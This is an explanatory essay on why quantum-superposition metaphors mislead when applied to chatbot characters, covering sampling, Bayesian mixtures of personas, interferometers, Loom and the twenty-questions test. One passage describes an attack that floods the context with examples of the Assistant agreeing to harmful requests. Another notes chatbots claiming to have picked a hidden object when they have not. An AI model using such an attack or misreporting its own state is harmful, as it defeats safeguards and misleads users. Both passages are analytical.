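# Quantum-superposition metaphors for chatbot characters and how they mislead

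## How a chatbot picks its words, and what superposition means in physics

Quantum-superposition metaphors for chatbots borrow words from quantum physics to explain how one program can speak in many voices, such as a polite assistant, a pirate or the villain of a novel. People who write about language models, the programs behind chatbots, often say that a chatbot holds all these characters "in superposition" and "collapses" to one of them when it speaks, or when a reader looks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopted the metaphor from the pseudonymous essayist Janus and described a dialogue agent as maintaining a superposition of characters that fit the conversation so far. By "superposition" they meant a probability distribution over all the possible characters.

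In physics, the word has a stricter meaning. A quantum superposition is a physical state that is a weighted sum of other states. The weights, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex numbers, so two possibilities can cancel, and an outcome that either would allow on its own never happens. Probabilities are never negative, so they cannot cancel. (Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, use "superposition" for something else, a way of packing many features into few dimensions.) Judging the metaphor requires knowing roughly how a language model produces text, and knowing at least one experiment in which superposition makes a visible difference.

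### The loop that writes the text

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. The text so far is called the context. In a chatbot, it includes the user's messages, any hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, and everything the model has written so far. Shanahan and colleagues define the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the context and wₙ₊₁ is the next token.

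The network turns the context, through many layers of arithmetic, into a list of numbers called the last hidden state. A final multiplication converts that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives a list of positive numbers that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. Ordinary code outside the network draws one token from this distribution, a step called sampling, and appends it to the context. The cycle then repeats with the longer context. *Stream of Belief* (2026) describes the same cycle for current models.

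Suppose the context is "The ship sailed into the" and the distribution gives "harbour" 0.4, "storm" 0.2 and "night" 0.1, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The code draws "storm". The next pass begins from "The ship sailed into the storm", and nothing in that text shows that "harbour" had been twice as likely. (Most systems keep some intermediate numbers from earlier passes to save time, but the same context would yield them again.) To make the draw, the code typically uses a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output is fully determined by a starting number. An operator can also have the code take the most probable token every time instead of drawing at random.

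Some experimental systems skip the step of drawing a single token. *Stream of Belief* describes a method that averages the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their next-token probabilities, and feeds the average back into the network. This carries several candidates forward together, but their weights are still probabilities, so none is negative.

Developers turn the loop into a chatbot by giving it a dialogue to continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, do this. Pre-training adjusts the network until it is good at predicting how documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads continue. The software then lays out a conversation as a script, with one part for the user and one for a character called the Assistant, and the model supplies the Assistant's lines. Post-training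 adjusts the network further to make helpful and accurate lines more probable and harmful ones less probable. After post-training, when somebody types a question, the network still computes a distribution over the next token of the script, and code still draws from it.

### Characters as a mixture

Shanahan and colleagues use the word simulacrum for a character that a model's text portrays, and simulator for the model together with its sampling code and user interface. A short context seldom settles which simulacrum is speaking. One can allow for this by writing the next-token distribution as a weighted average over the candidates:

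P(x | c) = Σₛ P(s | c) × P(x | s, c)

Here c is the context, x a possible next token and s a character. P(s | c) is the weight of the character given the context, P(x | s, c) is the probability that this character would produce x, and Σₛ adds up the products for all characters. The result is a mixture, which is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and sum to one.

For example, a story might open on a ship at anchor, with a figure in a cabin doorway about to speak. Given the context, the speaker could be a doctor, with weight 0.6, or a pirate, with weight 0.4. The doctor would begin with "Arr" with probability 0.01, and the pirate with probability 0.5. The mixture therefore gives "Arr" a probability of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206.

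Now the code draws "Arr". The pirate contributed 0.2 of the word's 0.206 probability, so the pirate's new weight is 0.2 / 0.206, or about 0.97, and the doctor's is about 0.03. This update is called conditioning, and it follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If the code had drawn a different opening word, the fact that it wasn't "Arr" would have counted mildly in the doctor's favour.

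| | Before anyone speaks | After "Arr" | After some other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the doctor | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Weight of the pirate | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Probability of this turn of events | | 0.206 | 0.794 |

Averaged over both possible outcomes, the pirate's later weight is 0.206 × 0.971 + 0.794 × 0.252, which is 0.4 again. So conditioning on words drawn from the mixture can leave little doubt about who is speaking in a particular run of the story, but on average it favours neither character.

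The mixture fits two accounts of where the text comes from. Somebody may secretly pick the doctor or the pirate at the outset and write every word in that voice, or nobody may ever pick, and each word comes from the mixture with newly updated weights. Suppose each character is as likely to say "Arr" for the second word as for the first. If somebody picks in secret, the probability of "Arr, arr" is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.5², which is 0.10006. If each word comes from the mixture, the probability is 0.206 for the first "Arr" times 0.4857 for the second, using the updated weights, which is also 0.10006. The two probabilities agree exactly for texts of any length, so a reader cannot tell from a finished text whether a character was chosen beforehand.

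Statisticians use the device without having characters in mind. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models a document by first drawing a hidden context and then drawing words that depend on it. That context could be a topic just as well as a speaker.

The formula describes the network's output and does not show that a doctor and a pirate exist anywhere inside the network, each with a number attached. The same 0.206 could come from three characters or from a single character who says "Arr" about a fifth of the time, and the network may compute the figure without using characters at all. Shanahan and colleagues say explicitly that their vocabulary does not commit them to a view on whether simulacra are represented inside the system. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) write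 the same formula for methods of reasoning instead of characters, and call it a property of the ideal distribution "rather than a claim about learned internal circuits".

The researchers did, however, check whether trained models behave as the formula suggests. Each of their puzzles has a stock of resources, rules for converting one resource into another, and a goal to reach. Two search methods can solve them. Breadth-first search looks at every option one step away before going deeper, while depth-first search follows one line as far as it leads and then backs up. The researchers trained a model of 4 billion parameters on 20,000 puzzles, each with a worked solution by each method and no label showing which was which. They then drew eight solutions from the model for each of 200 new puzzles, and 94.5% of the puzzles had at least one correct solution by each method. In further runs with models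 of 4 to 14 billion parameters and the larger training sets, the successful solutions split nearly evenly between the methods, and switches between methods partway through a solution almost disappeared.

As in the doctor and pirate example, the weights stay near 0.5 until the step where the breadth-first and depth-first solutions diverge, then move to near 1 and 0. This case is clearer than conversation because the solutions diverge at a definite step, whereas a doctor and a pirate share most of their vocabulary.

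There is rougher evidence of the same kind from a large chatbot model. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 personas, including a pirate, a dragon and a librarian. G. then ran such text through the model in its ordinary Assistant setting and measured how improbable the model rated each token. It rated the early tokens very improbable and later ones less so, as one would expect if the weight were shifting from the Assistant to another character. G. reads the wider results as a sign of implicit Bayesian inference, but grants that the evidence is correlational and does not identify the circuits responsible.

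Marks and colleagues also apply the idea to how chatbots are trained. In the persona selection model, pre-training produces a distribution over personas. Post-training revises this distribution as if each training example were evidence about the Assistant, and the context conditions it further whenever the chatbot runs. The researchers use this model to explain a known attack that works by filling the context with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests. So many examples amount to overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

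### One photon and two paths

A Mach–Zehnder interferometer, a tabletop arrangement of mirrors that dates from the 1890s, clearly demonstrates superposition in the physicist's sense. Zwiebach (2016) explains it to MIT students in *Experiments with photons*. A photon, a single particle of light, enters from the lower side and meets a balanced beam splitter, a plate that is equally likely to reflect it or let it through. An upper and a lower path then lead via mirrors to a second balanced beam splitter, which has two detectors, D0 and D1, behind it.

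Two numbers describe the photon between the beam splitters, an amplitude α for the upper path and an amplitude β for the lower one. The squared size of each amplitude gives the probability of finding the photon on that path, so the two squares must sum to one. After the first beam splitter, both amplitudes are 1/√2, so somebody who looked would find the photon on each path half the time.

At the second beam splitter, each path sends part of its amplitude towards each detector. Each part is multiplied by another factor of 1/√2, and the part that reflects from below also changes sign. D0 therefore receives 1/2 from the upper path and 1/2 from the lower, which add to 1. D1 receives 1/2 from the upper path and −1/2 from the lower, which add to 0. The amplitudes are added before they are squared, which gives probabilities of 1 and 0. In the MIT OpenCourseWare recording of the lecture, the professor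 says that "every single photon ends up in D0". Physicists call this adding and cancelling of amplitudes interference.

Blocking the lower path raises the share of photons that reach D1 from none to a quarter. The block absorbs half the photons. The other half reach the second beam splitter from above, with nothing from below to cancel against, and divide evenly between D0 and D1. Zwiebach then describes a thought experiment by the physicists Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman, in which the block is a bomb that any photon hitting it will set off. A photon at D1 then proves that a live bomb sits on the lower path, although the photon did not set it off. Experiments without bombs have confirmed the effect.

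Suppose instead that an experimenter removes the first beam splitter and tosses a coin to decide whether each photon takes the upper or the lower path. Whichever path the photon takes, the second beam splitter sends it to each detector with probability 1/2. The coin toss makes a mixture of the two paths, and no interference occurs.

| Arrangement | D0 | D1 | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
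| Both paths open, sign of the lower amplitude reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower path blocked | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One path per photon, by coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The table also has a row for a phase shifter, a piece of material that multiplies the amplitude on one path by a fixed factor. With a factor of −1 on the lower path, the photon is still equally likely to be found on either path, but every photon now goes to D1. The path probabilities are the same for the two open arrangements and the coin toss, but the detector results differ in all three cases. Anyone who thinks a superposed photon is really on one path, and that we just don't know which, will wrongly expect the arrangement in the first row to give the results in the last.

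### The table with the extra entries

Physicists write both superpositions and mixtures as density matrices. For the interferometer, the density matrix is a square table with a row and a column for each path. The two diagonal entries are the probabilities of finding the photon on the upper and lower paths, and the two off-diagonal entries link the paths. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Density Matrices I* (2018) calls the diagonal entries populations and the off-diagonal entries coherences. *Mixed States*, a set of online notes, also calls the coherences interference terms, which is the more convenient name here. In a half-and-half mixture, the interference terms are zero.

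| Entry | Both paths open | Both open, sign reversed | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path (diagonal) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower path (diagonal) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each of the two interference terms | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Resulting probability at D0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the rows above it, because for this interferometer the probability at D0 is half the sum of all four entries. The diagonal entries contribute 0.5 in every case, so the whole difference comes from the interference terms, which add 0.5, subtract 0.5 or contribute nothing.

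Only some measurements distinguish a superposition from a mixture. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of polarized light, whose waves vibrate in a particular direction. One beam vibrates at 45 degrees, which makes it a superposition of horizontal and vertical. Another is an equal mixture of a horizontal beam and a vertical one. A horizontal filter passes half of each beam, and so does a vertical filter, so these measurements don't distinguish the two. A filter set to 45 degrees passes all of the first beam and one set to the opposite diagonal passes none of it, while either filter passes half of the mixture. The probabilities for one kind of measurement therefore never show that something is in superposition. That takes a second kind of measurement, whose results depend on the interference terms.

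Some states fall between a full superposition and a mixture. Michigan State University's *The 'Density Operator'* (2009), a course lecture, works out a partly mixed state whose interference terms are smaller than those of a full superposition but not zero, so some interference remains. The lecture describes a mixture as a system that is either in one state or in another, "but we don't know which one", which is close to what a reader knows about the figure in the cabin door.

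In physics, collapse is the change in a system's state when it is measured. If a detector finds the photon on the upper path, the photon's state becomes the upper path alone, and no lower-path amplitude remains to interfere. There is an old dispute about how literally to take this. The Michigan State University lecture shows that a system entangled with its surroundings, so that the state of each depends on the other, gives results as if it had landed in one of its states at random, even though the system and surroundings together have not collapsed. The lecture leaves open whether collapse is real or an illusion.

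The word "superposition" can mislead even in physics. In *Let's talk about quantum 2.0*, Crease, Carter and Elia (2023) complain as philosophers that it suggests a cloud of states from which some outside cause selects one while the others vanish, a picture that does not closely match the phenomena. Talk of superposed chatbot characters suggests roughly the same picture, which is easier to apply to chatbots than the interference terms that explain the experimental results.

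### A test for the metaphor

Suppose the doctor and the pirate were quantum states, so that the photon's arithmetic applied to them, with the same weights as before, 0.6 and 0.4, and the same chances of saying "Arr" when alone. The doctor would contribute an amplitude of √0.6 × √0.01, about 0.077, and the pirate one of √0.4 × √0.5, about 0.447. If the amplitudes have the same sign, they add up to 0.525, whose square is 0.275. If they have opposite signs, they partly cancel to 0.370, whose square is 0.137. The mixture value of 0.206 is exactly halfway between the two squares. Interference between quantum characters could therefore raise or lower the probability of "Arr" by up to 0.069, depending on their relative sign, while a mixture of characters has no interference term.

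To look for the gap, an experimenter would first need the chances of "Arr" for the doctor alone and for the pirate alone. The obvious way to get them is to rewrite the context so that it makes clear who is speaking. But a different context can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to quantum theory, so a mismatch would prove little by itself. Physicists have stricter tests, such as Bell's inequalities, which are limits on how strongly separate results can agree under certain classical assumptions.

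The next-token distribution consists of positive numbers, which the sampling code treats as ordinary probabilities. Inside the network, many numbers are negative and cancel positive ones all the time, but cancellation alone isn't interference, since credits and debits in a bank account cancel too. To count as interference in the physicist's sense, the cancelling numbers would have to belong to the alternatives themselves, here the characters, and combine before anything turns them into probabilities.

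Running on classical hardware does not settle every question about what a network stores. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained ordinary networks to predict sequences that a small quantum system could generate. They found that the networks' internal numbers mapped onto density matrices, including the interference terms. These matrices summarised what to expect next in a specially built sequence, and the study did not involve characters. The result is still a reason to ask separately whether anything in a chatbot's output, its sampling code or the numbers inside its network plays the part of the interference terms.

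## The comparison of GPT-3 with many-worlds physics

Much of the quantum vocabulary for chatbots goes back to a paper about software for writing fiction. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) compared GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text and had no fixed Assistant character, so its continuations of a single prompt could differ widely.

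The comparison starts from repeated sampling. Running the sampling loop twice on the same prompt usually produces two different texts, because the draws differ. Reynolds and McDonell proposed keeping both texts and continuing each several times. They called the resulting tree, which has the prompt at its root, a multiverse.

In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, measurement does not collapse the superposition. When a detector could find a photon on either of two paths, both results occur, each in its own branch of the world with an experimenter who saw only that result. The branches then decohere, which means that entanglement with their surroundings leaves practically no interference between them, so they develop separately from then on. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that GPT-3 can generate a universe of this kind, with a practically endless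 number of futures branching from any given present.

### Two kinds of multiplicity

The paper's most useful idea is its distinction between two reasons a text can have many continuations. Dynamic multiplicity is the range of futures that could follow from the same present. Interpretational multiplicity is the range of presents that fit the text, since no description mentions everything that might matter later.

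Suppose that in a prompt, a prisoner's old teacher slips her a key and tells her the north gate will be unguarded at midnight. The text leaves open whether the teacher is loyal or works for the warden, which is interpretational multiplicity. Even if he is loyal, a guard may walk past, which is dynamic multiplicity. Say the teacher is loyal with probability 0.7, and the prisoner escapes with probability 0.8 if he is and 0.1 if he isn't.

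| | She escapes | She is caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher loyal | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Teacher working for the warden | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

A writer who generated a hundred continuations would see about 59 escapes and might conclude that the plot was close to a coin toss. But much of the spread comes from the teacher. The law of total variance, a standard rule in statistics, splits the variance of an outcome into the average variance within each case and the variance between the cases:

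0.59 × 0.41 = (0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.09) + 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1)²

The left side is 0.242. On the right, the bracketed part is the dynamic share, 0.139, and the last term is the interpretational share, 0.103, or about 43% of the total. If the writer adds a sentence that establishes the teacher's loyalty, the interpretational share disappears and the chance of escape rises to 0.8. Only a dynamic share is then left, and she can remove it only by deciding what happens at the gate.

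This is the mixture formula again, with possible presents in place of characters. The weights P(s | c) represent the interpretational multiplicity, and the terms P(x | s, c) represent the dynamic multiplicity. Conditioning also works as before and, like the formula, requires no physics. If the prisoner is caught in the sampled text, the probability that the teacher betrayed her rises from 0.30 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

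The distinction also helped Reynolds and McDonell explain why their test users had little trouble keeping long stories consistent, even though GPT-3 could process only a limited stretch of text at once. The early chapters were no longer in the model's input, but the recent text was still compatible with them, so some continuations agreed with the earlier events and users could pick those.

Reynolds and McDonell also use the word "superposition" for the possible worlds a reader imagines when a story has a mysterious mentor who may be good or evil. They add that these worlds interact, because the hero knows that the mentor's loyalty is in doubt and acts accordingly. But the hero's doubt is an ordinary fact within each version of the story. The version with the good mentor does not cancel anything in the version with the evil one, whereas the two paths of the interferometer cancel at D1.

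### Loom

Reynolds and McDonell had already spent several months testing tools that displayed GPT-3's continuations as a tree. Loom is the public tool of this kind. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to a printed collection of Janus's essays, the multiverse idea helped inspire Janus to develop it. Until then, OpenAI's test page and AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, had offered one continuation at a time.

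In *loom*, the tool's public code repository, the developer socketteer lists commands for generating any number of continuations from a passage, editing them in place, moving them to a different parent and merging them. A user can save a tree as a file and combine it with another. A button labelled "Wavefunction" opens a chart that shows possible continuations as blocks. Clicking a block zooms in on it, which is called renormalizing in the instructions. This in effect conditions on that block having been sampled. Despite the button's name, the chart shows only probabilities, because GPT-3 doesn't produce amplitudes.

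### What *Simulators* took from physics

Janus's *Simulators* (2022) brought this way of talking to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where it became one of the most upvoted posts. It mainly compares GPT to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, the failure shows the limits of the student, not of the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the pen. Similarly, a wrong answer from one simulated character does not show that the model cannot produce the right answer through another.

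Janus compares GPT's relation to its text with the relation of quantum physics to a person taking a test, then offers Conway's Game of Life as an equally good comparison. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, without chance, so the argument doesn't depend on quantum theory. Janus mentions superposition once in the essay, remarking in passing that the intentions of a character and its implied author exist largely in "indeterminate superpositions". "Everett branch" also appears once, in an aside about how much the laws of physics allow beyond what exists around us. Janus left a full treatment of the physics analogy for a later post.

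Janus's own table of simulators distinguishes GPT from physics, listing GPT as "evidential" and physics as not. Physical laws evolve whatever state the world is in, whereas GPT has only a partial description, which it uses as evidence about the rest. A few pages of text leave most of a scene open, and the model fills in details as the story requires them. This openness is interpretational multiplicity. It has no obvious place in many-worlds physics, where the overall quantum state is definite, however many branches it has.

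Janus also treats irreducible chance in the laws of physics as equivalent to noise from hidden variables that nobody can ever know. The two are equivalent for predicting text, much as a reader cannot tell whether somebody chose the doctor or the pirate in advance. But they are not always equivalent in quantum physics, because experiments on Bell's inequalities have ruled out a large class of hidden-variable accounts.

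In the comments under *Simulators*, Rohin Shah restated its practical advice without any physics. Shah suggested that one can predict what a model trained only on text will write by working out which real-world process most probably produced the context, then predicting what that process would write next. Shah thought this was literally false but a good first approximation. Oliver Habryka replied that it does little more than describe the task the model was trained on, and doubted that anything like a simulation goes on inside the network. Both were arguing about prediction, not the physics analogy. The blogger Scott Alexander kept the comparison with physical law in *Janus Simulators*, a summary of the essay for a wider readership, explaining that GPT simulates how texts play out as physics simulates how events do.

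### Copying, revisiting and merging branches

A branch in Loom is text, so a user can copy it, change a word and run the model on both versions. The model gives the same next-token distribution for identical copies.

Quantum states do not allow this, because the no-cloning theorem rules out any device that copies an arbitrary unknown state. The theorem holds because a quantum device acts on each part of a superposition separately and adds up the results. For example, a copier might respond to a photon on the upper path by putting a second photon on an upper path of its own, and do likewise for the lower path. If it receives a photon with amplitude 1/√2 on each path, it produces an amplitude of 1/√2 for both photons on upper paths and 1/√2 for both on lower paths. With two true copies, all four combinations would have an amplitude of 1/2, including the two in which the photons take different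 paths. The copier has entangled the photons instead of copying the state, so an experimenter would find them on matching paths every time, while true copies would match only half the time.

The no-cloning theorem concerns unknown quantum states. A physicist who knows how a photon was prepared can prepare another one the same way, and anybody can copy a list of detector results. A chatbot's context can be copied like that list. The model also computes its full next-token distribution in one pass, and a program can read all of it, whereas a single photon gives one detector click, which isn't enough to work out the amplitudes.

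Users of Loom can move between branches with the arrow keys, but in many-worlds physics, as Reynolds and McDonell point out, nobody in one decohered branch can observe or influence another. People can also join branches of text by hand. The 2021 tool let a passage have several parents, so that separate plots could lead to one event, and allowed loops for stories about time travel. The model does not create such joins when it generates the tree by itself. A person decides that one passage may follow either of two others, and this decision does not add or cancel any amplitudes.

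In one case, separate paths through a model's output lead to the same text without anyone's help. Many words can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the model might write "storm" as one token or as "st" followed by "orm". If the first has probability 0.20 and the second 0.001, the word appears with probability 0.201. A second path can only make the word more probable, whereas opening the interferometer's second path stopped photons from reaching D1.

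Decoherence explains why the analogy works as well as it does. Once interference between branches is negligible, their weights follow the ordinary rules of probability, just as the probabilities in a tree of sampled texts do. The lack of interference in a chatbot's output is therefore a weaker objection to Reynolds and McDonell's comparison than to the claim that characters are in quantum superposition. But a board game with dice follows the same rules, so this similarity gives no reason to prefer quantum physics as the model for GPT-3.

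### Continuations that nobody draws

On the many-worlds view, all branches are real, and the equation that governs the quantum state carries every one of them forward. A language model computes far less. In the example of the ship that sailed into the storm, the network gave "harbour" a probability of 0.4, but the code drew "storm", so the network never computed how the story would have continued from "harbour".

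If every step offered just two plausible tokens, a 100-token passage would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. A Loom user who asks for five continuations of a prompt, then five of each of those, and so on for five rounds, gets only 3,905 passages. The others exist only as possibilities, like chess games that the rules allow but nobody has played.

The same point applies to a small tree made with a newer program, coloom. *First Cloth* (2026) displays the first tree grown with it, which has four passages and one fork. A human wrote the opening, about a person and a machine at a loom, and a version of GPT-4 without chatbot training supplied two continuations. The most probable next token was "working", with a probability of about 0.15 (log probability −1.88). Other tokens shared the remaining 0.85, and the tree follows at most one of them.

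So the sentence "the villain is still there in another branch" could be true of a physical multiverse, if many-worlds is right, but for a chatbot it is true only if somebody has actually generated the branch with the villain. (Whether a particular draw also splits the physical world is a separate matter, which depends on what makes the draw.)

### Collapse in a theory without collapse

Reynolds and McDonell kept to Everett's interpretation, explaining that observers become part of the world's indeterminacy rather than collapsing it into a single present. Later texts also used the idea of collapse. In an unpublished passage that appears in *A note on semiotic physics*, Janus combines the two in one sentence, likening sampling to "wavefunction collapse" and the resulting text to "an Everett branch in an implicit multiverse". *Conditioned inference*, an archived page of notes, develops the collapse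 comparison, describing each pass through the model as a step in time and the selection of a token as a measurement that collapses the wave function.

Collapse and branching come from rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, since Everett's has no collapse. A writer may use either one, but combining them allows contradictory conclusions about the same chatbot, for instance that its other characters have vanished and that they still exist in other branches.

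The combined version also puts chance in the wrong place. Janus compares GPT with an "indeterministic time evolution operator", a rule that involves chance in moving from one state to the next. In textbook quantum theory, a state changes deterministically until somebody measures it, and chance enters only with the measurement. Chance likewise enters a language model only when the code draws a token, so a more careful version of the analogy would have fitted better.

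Neither interpretation describes what people do with Loom, though. A user who asks for five continuations of one prompt would have to collapse the same state five times, which physics does not allow because the first measurement changes the state. The closest laboratory equivalent is preparing five photons in the same way and measuring each once, which physicists would describe as repeating an experiment, whichever interpretation they accept.

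### The analogy as a design guide

Reynolds and McDonell offered the comparison as an analogy in a paper about how people might write with GPT-3. It was useful there because it encouraged them to see the alternatives to a sentence as worth keeping, and to build software that displays them. The idea also had other sources. By their account, demand for the tree came from users of an ordinary GPT-3 writing assistant who wanted faster access to more of its suggestions, and writers had used branching-fiction programs such as Storyspace for decades.

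To decide where to branch, they suggested drawing different tokens until the tokens' combined probability reaches a threshold. Branching after every few tokens would waste effort, because at many points one token has a probability above 0.99 and any alternative makes nonsense. With a threshold of 0.7, a near-certain token would produce a single branch. After "The ship sailed into the", the program could stop once it had drawn "harbour", "storm" and "night", and grow a branch from each. This method relies on reading the probabilities before choosing among them, which cannot be done with a single photon.

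The evidence that the tool helped writers is thin. Five people tested it and produced the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, and three of them reported a creative freedom they had not previously imagined. Reynolds and McDonell do not report a comparison with writers using a plain text editor. They do report that when the interface made it easy to generate branches but hard to edit or rearrange them, users became passive and mostly chose among what the model offered. The remedy was to give people more ways to rewrite the tree and join its branches, which the inhabitants of an Everettian multiverse cannot do.

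## The game of twenty questions and the character not yet chosen

Unlike Loom's users, who see many continuations of one text, somebody talking to an ordinary chatbot sees one reply at a time and may wonder which character is giving it. Shanahan and colleagues took up this question in a preprint in May 2023. When they published the paper in *Nature* that November, its abstract presented role-play as the main idea and did not mention superposition.

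Shanahan and colleagues introduced superposition as a second metaphor to correct a flaw in their first, role-play. "Role-play" suggests an actor who has studied a part and knows the character's history in advance. A dialogue agent has no such preparation, so they compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, who finds out who the character is as the scene goes on.

They use "superposition" at two levels. At each step, the possible next tokens are in superposition, and sampling collapses them to one. Over the whole conversation, the agent maintains a superposition of simulacra, which they define as a distribution over all possible simulacra. Sampling collapses the tokens completely, because the code draws one and discards the rest, but it only changes the characters' weights. In the ship example, "Arr" left the doctor with a weight of 0.03, while a neutral word such as "The" would have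 barely changed either character's weight.

Shanahan and colleagues add that only a tiny subset of the possible characters has a probability much above zero at any moment. Their vocabulary describes how models behave, mainly before post-training, and leaves open what the network represents inside.

### An object made up along the way

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks the object first. A chatbot told to think of an object will claim to have done so, but according to Shanahan and colleagues, it makes up its answers as the game proceeds, keeping each one consistent with the earlier ones. Each answer rules out some objects, and the researchers describe those that still fit as being in superposition.

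The argument relies on a button, common in chat programs, that discards the last reply and generates another. Suppose the human player gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot names an elephant. The player presses the button, and this time the chatbot names a whale, which also fits all the earlier answers. If the chatbot had chosen an elephant at the start, it should have named an elephant again.

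The test works because regeneration returns the model to exactly the same state. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the tokens processed so far determine the state of a standard language model with fixed parameters. Two games with the same transcript therefore leave the model in the same state, and the games cannot differ until the code draws the answer. If one game ends with an elephant and the other with a whale, the difference arose in that draw, and no choice specific to either game can have existed earlier.

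A model might still strongly favour elephants every time it reads a certain transcript, as Shkolnikov grants. But having the same preference in every copy of the game is different from having picked an object in this one. What the network's activations hold at that point is a separate question.

The regenerate button is most informative early in the game. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ objects, or about a million, so after several good questions only one familiar object may fit. The chatbot will then name that object on every regeneration, whether or not it had chosen it beforehand.

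### A card, a die and a qubit

We can picture the object before the reveal in at least three ways. It could be like a card in a sealed envelope, which has a definite face that the guesser hasn't seen. It could be like a die that nobody has rolled, which has no result yet, only a chance of each result. It could also be like a qubit, the simplest quantum system, which has two possible results when measured. A qubit in superposition has no result yet either, but its two possibilities have amplitudes and can interfere. The photon with two possible paths is a qubit.

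Suppose the answers so far leave an elephant with probability 0.6 and a whale with probability 0.4. On the first reveal, all three pictures give an elephant 60% of the time. The qubit's amplitudes are √0.6 for the elephant and √0.4 for the whale.

A second reveal distinguishes the card from the die and the qubit. The card shows the same face every time, so two reveals always agree. Two rolls of the die agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The button restores the position before the reveal, so the equivalent for the qubit is to measure a second qubit prepared in the same way. Two such qubits also agree with probability 0.52.

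Further regeneration does not separate the die from the qubit. For any list of probabilities, a physicist can write down amplitudes whose squares match it, so a user who regenerated the reveal a million times would still have frequencies that fit both pictures. Telling them apart takes a different operation before the measurement, such as the second beam splitter in the interferometer. Imagine a mixing step that turns a definite elephant into an even chance of either animal, and does the same to a definite whale. Applied to the card or the die, it gives an elephant half the time. Applied to the qubit, with the amplitudes adding for the elephant, it gives

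(√0.6 + √0.4)² / 2 ≈ 0.99

| | Card | Die | Qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result exists before the reveal | yes | no | no |
| First reveal is an elephant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two reveals from the same position agree | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Elephant after the mixing step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The regenerate button supplies only the second and third rows. Shanahan and colleagues were therefore right that a chatbot may have chosen nothing when it claims to have an object in mind, and their test shows this well. But the test does not support the quantum part of the vocabulary, because a die roll would explain every result it can produce. One would also expect the process to resemble a die roll, since the program is an ordinary computer drawing from a list of probabilities.

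Reveals can agree even if there was no card, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Five reveals from the die above would all agree about 9% of the time, or about 95% of the time if the elephant's probability were 0.99. If an operator sets the code to always take the most probable token, every press will give the same reveal.

Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because a player might have a card and misreport it at random. To rule this out, an experimenter has to check that the same model reports a choice reliably when one exists.

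### Asking about every number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, replaced the objects with numbers and asked about every candidate. They told 17 models to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without revealing it. A scripted reply confirmed that the model had done so. They then asked one question, such as whether the number was 7, and recorded the answer. They ran 200 trials for each of the ten numbers, starting afresh each time, and added up the ten rates of "yes" answers.

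If an honest player picks one number per trial, the rates must add up to 1, because the correct answer is "yes" for exactly one of the ten questions. This holds even if the player favors 7 and avoids 1, as people tend to.

Seven of the models, including three versions of GPT-4o or its smaller sibling GPT-4o-Mini, never answered "yes" to anything, so their sum was 0. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64 and the largest Llama 3.1 model 1.195, the highest of all. (The printed value for o1-Mini is −0.005, which must be a mistake, since rates cannot be negative.)

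Two models scored close to 1, a possible sign of a hidden number, but the match disappeared when the researchers changed the range. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085. It confirmed 7 in 60.5% of trials, 6 in 20% and 8 in 12.5%, and never confirmed 1 or 2.

| Range of numbers | Sum of "yes" rates, GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.60 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
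| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |

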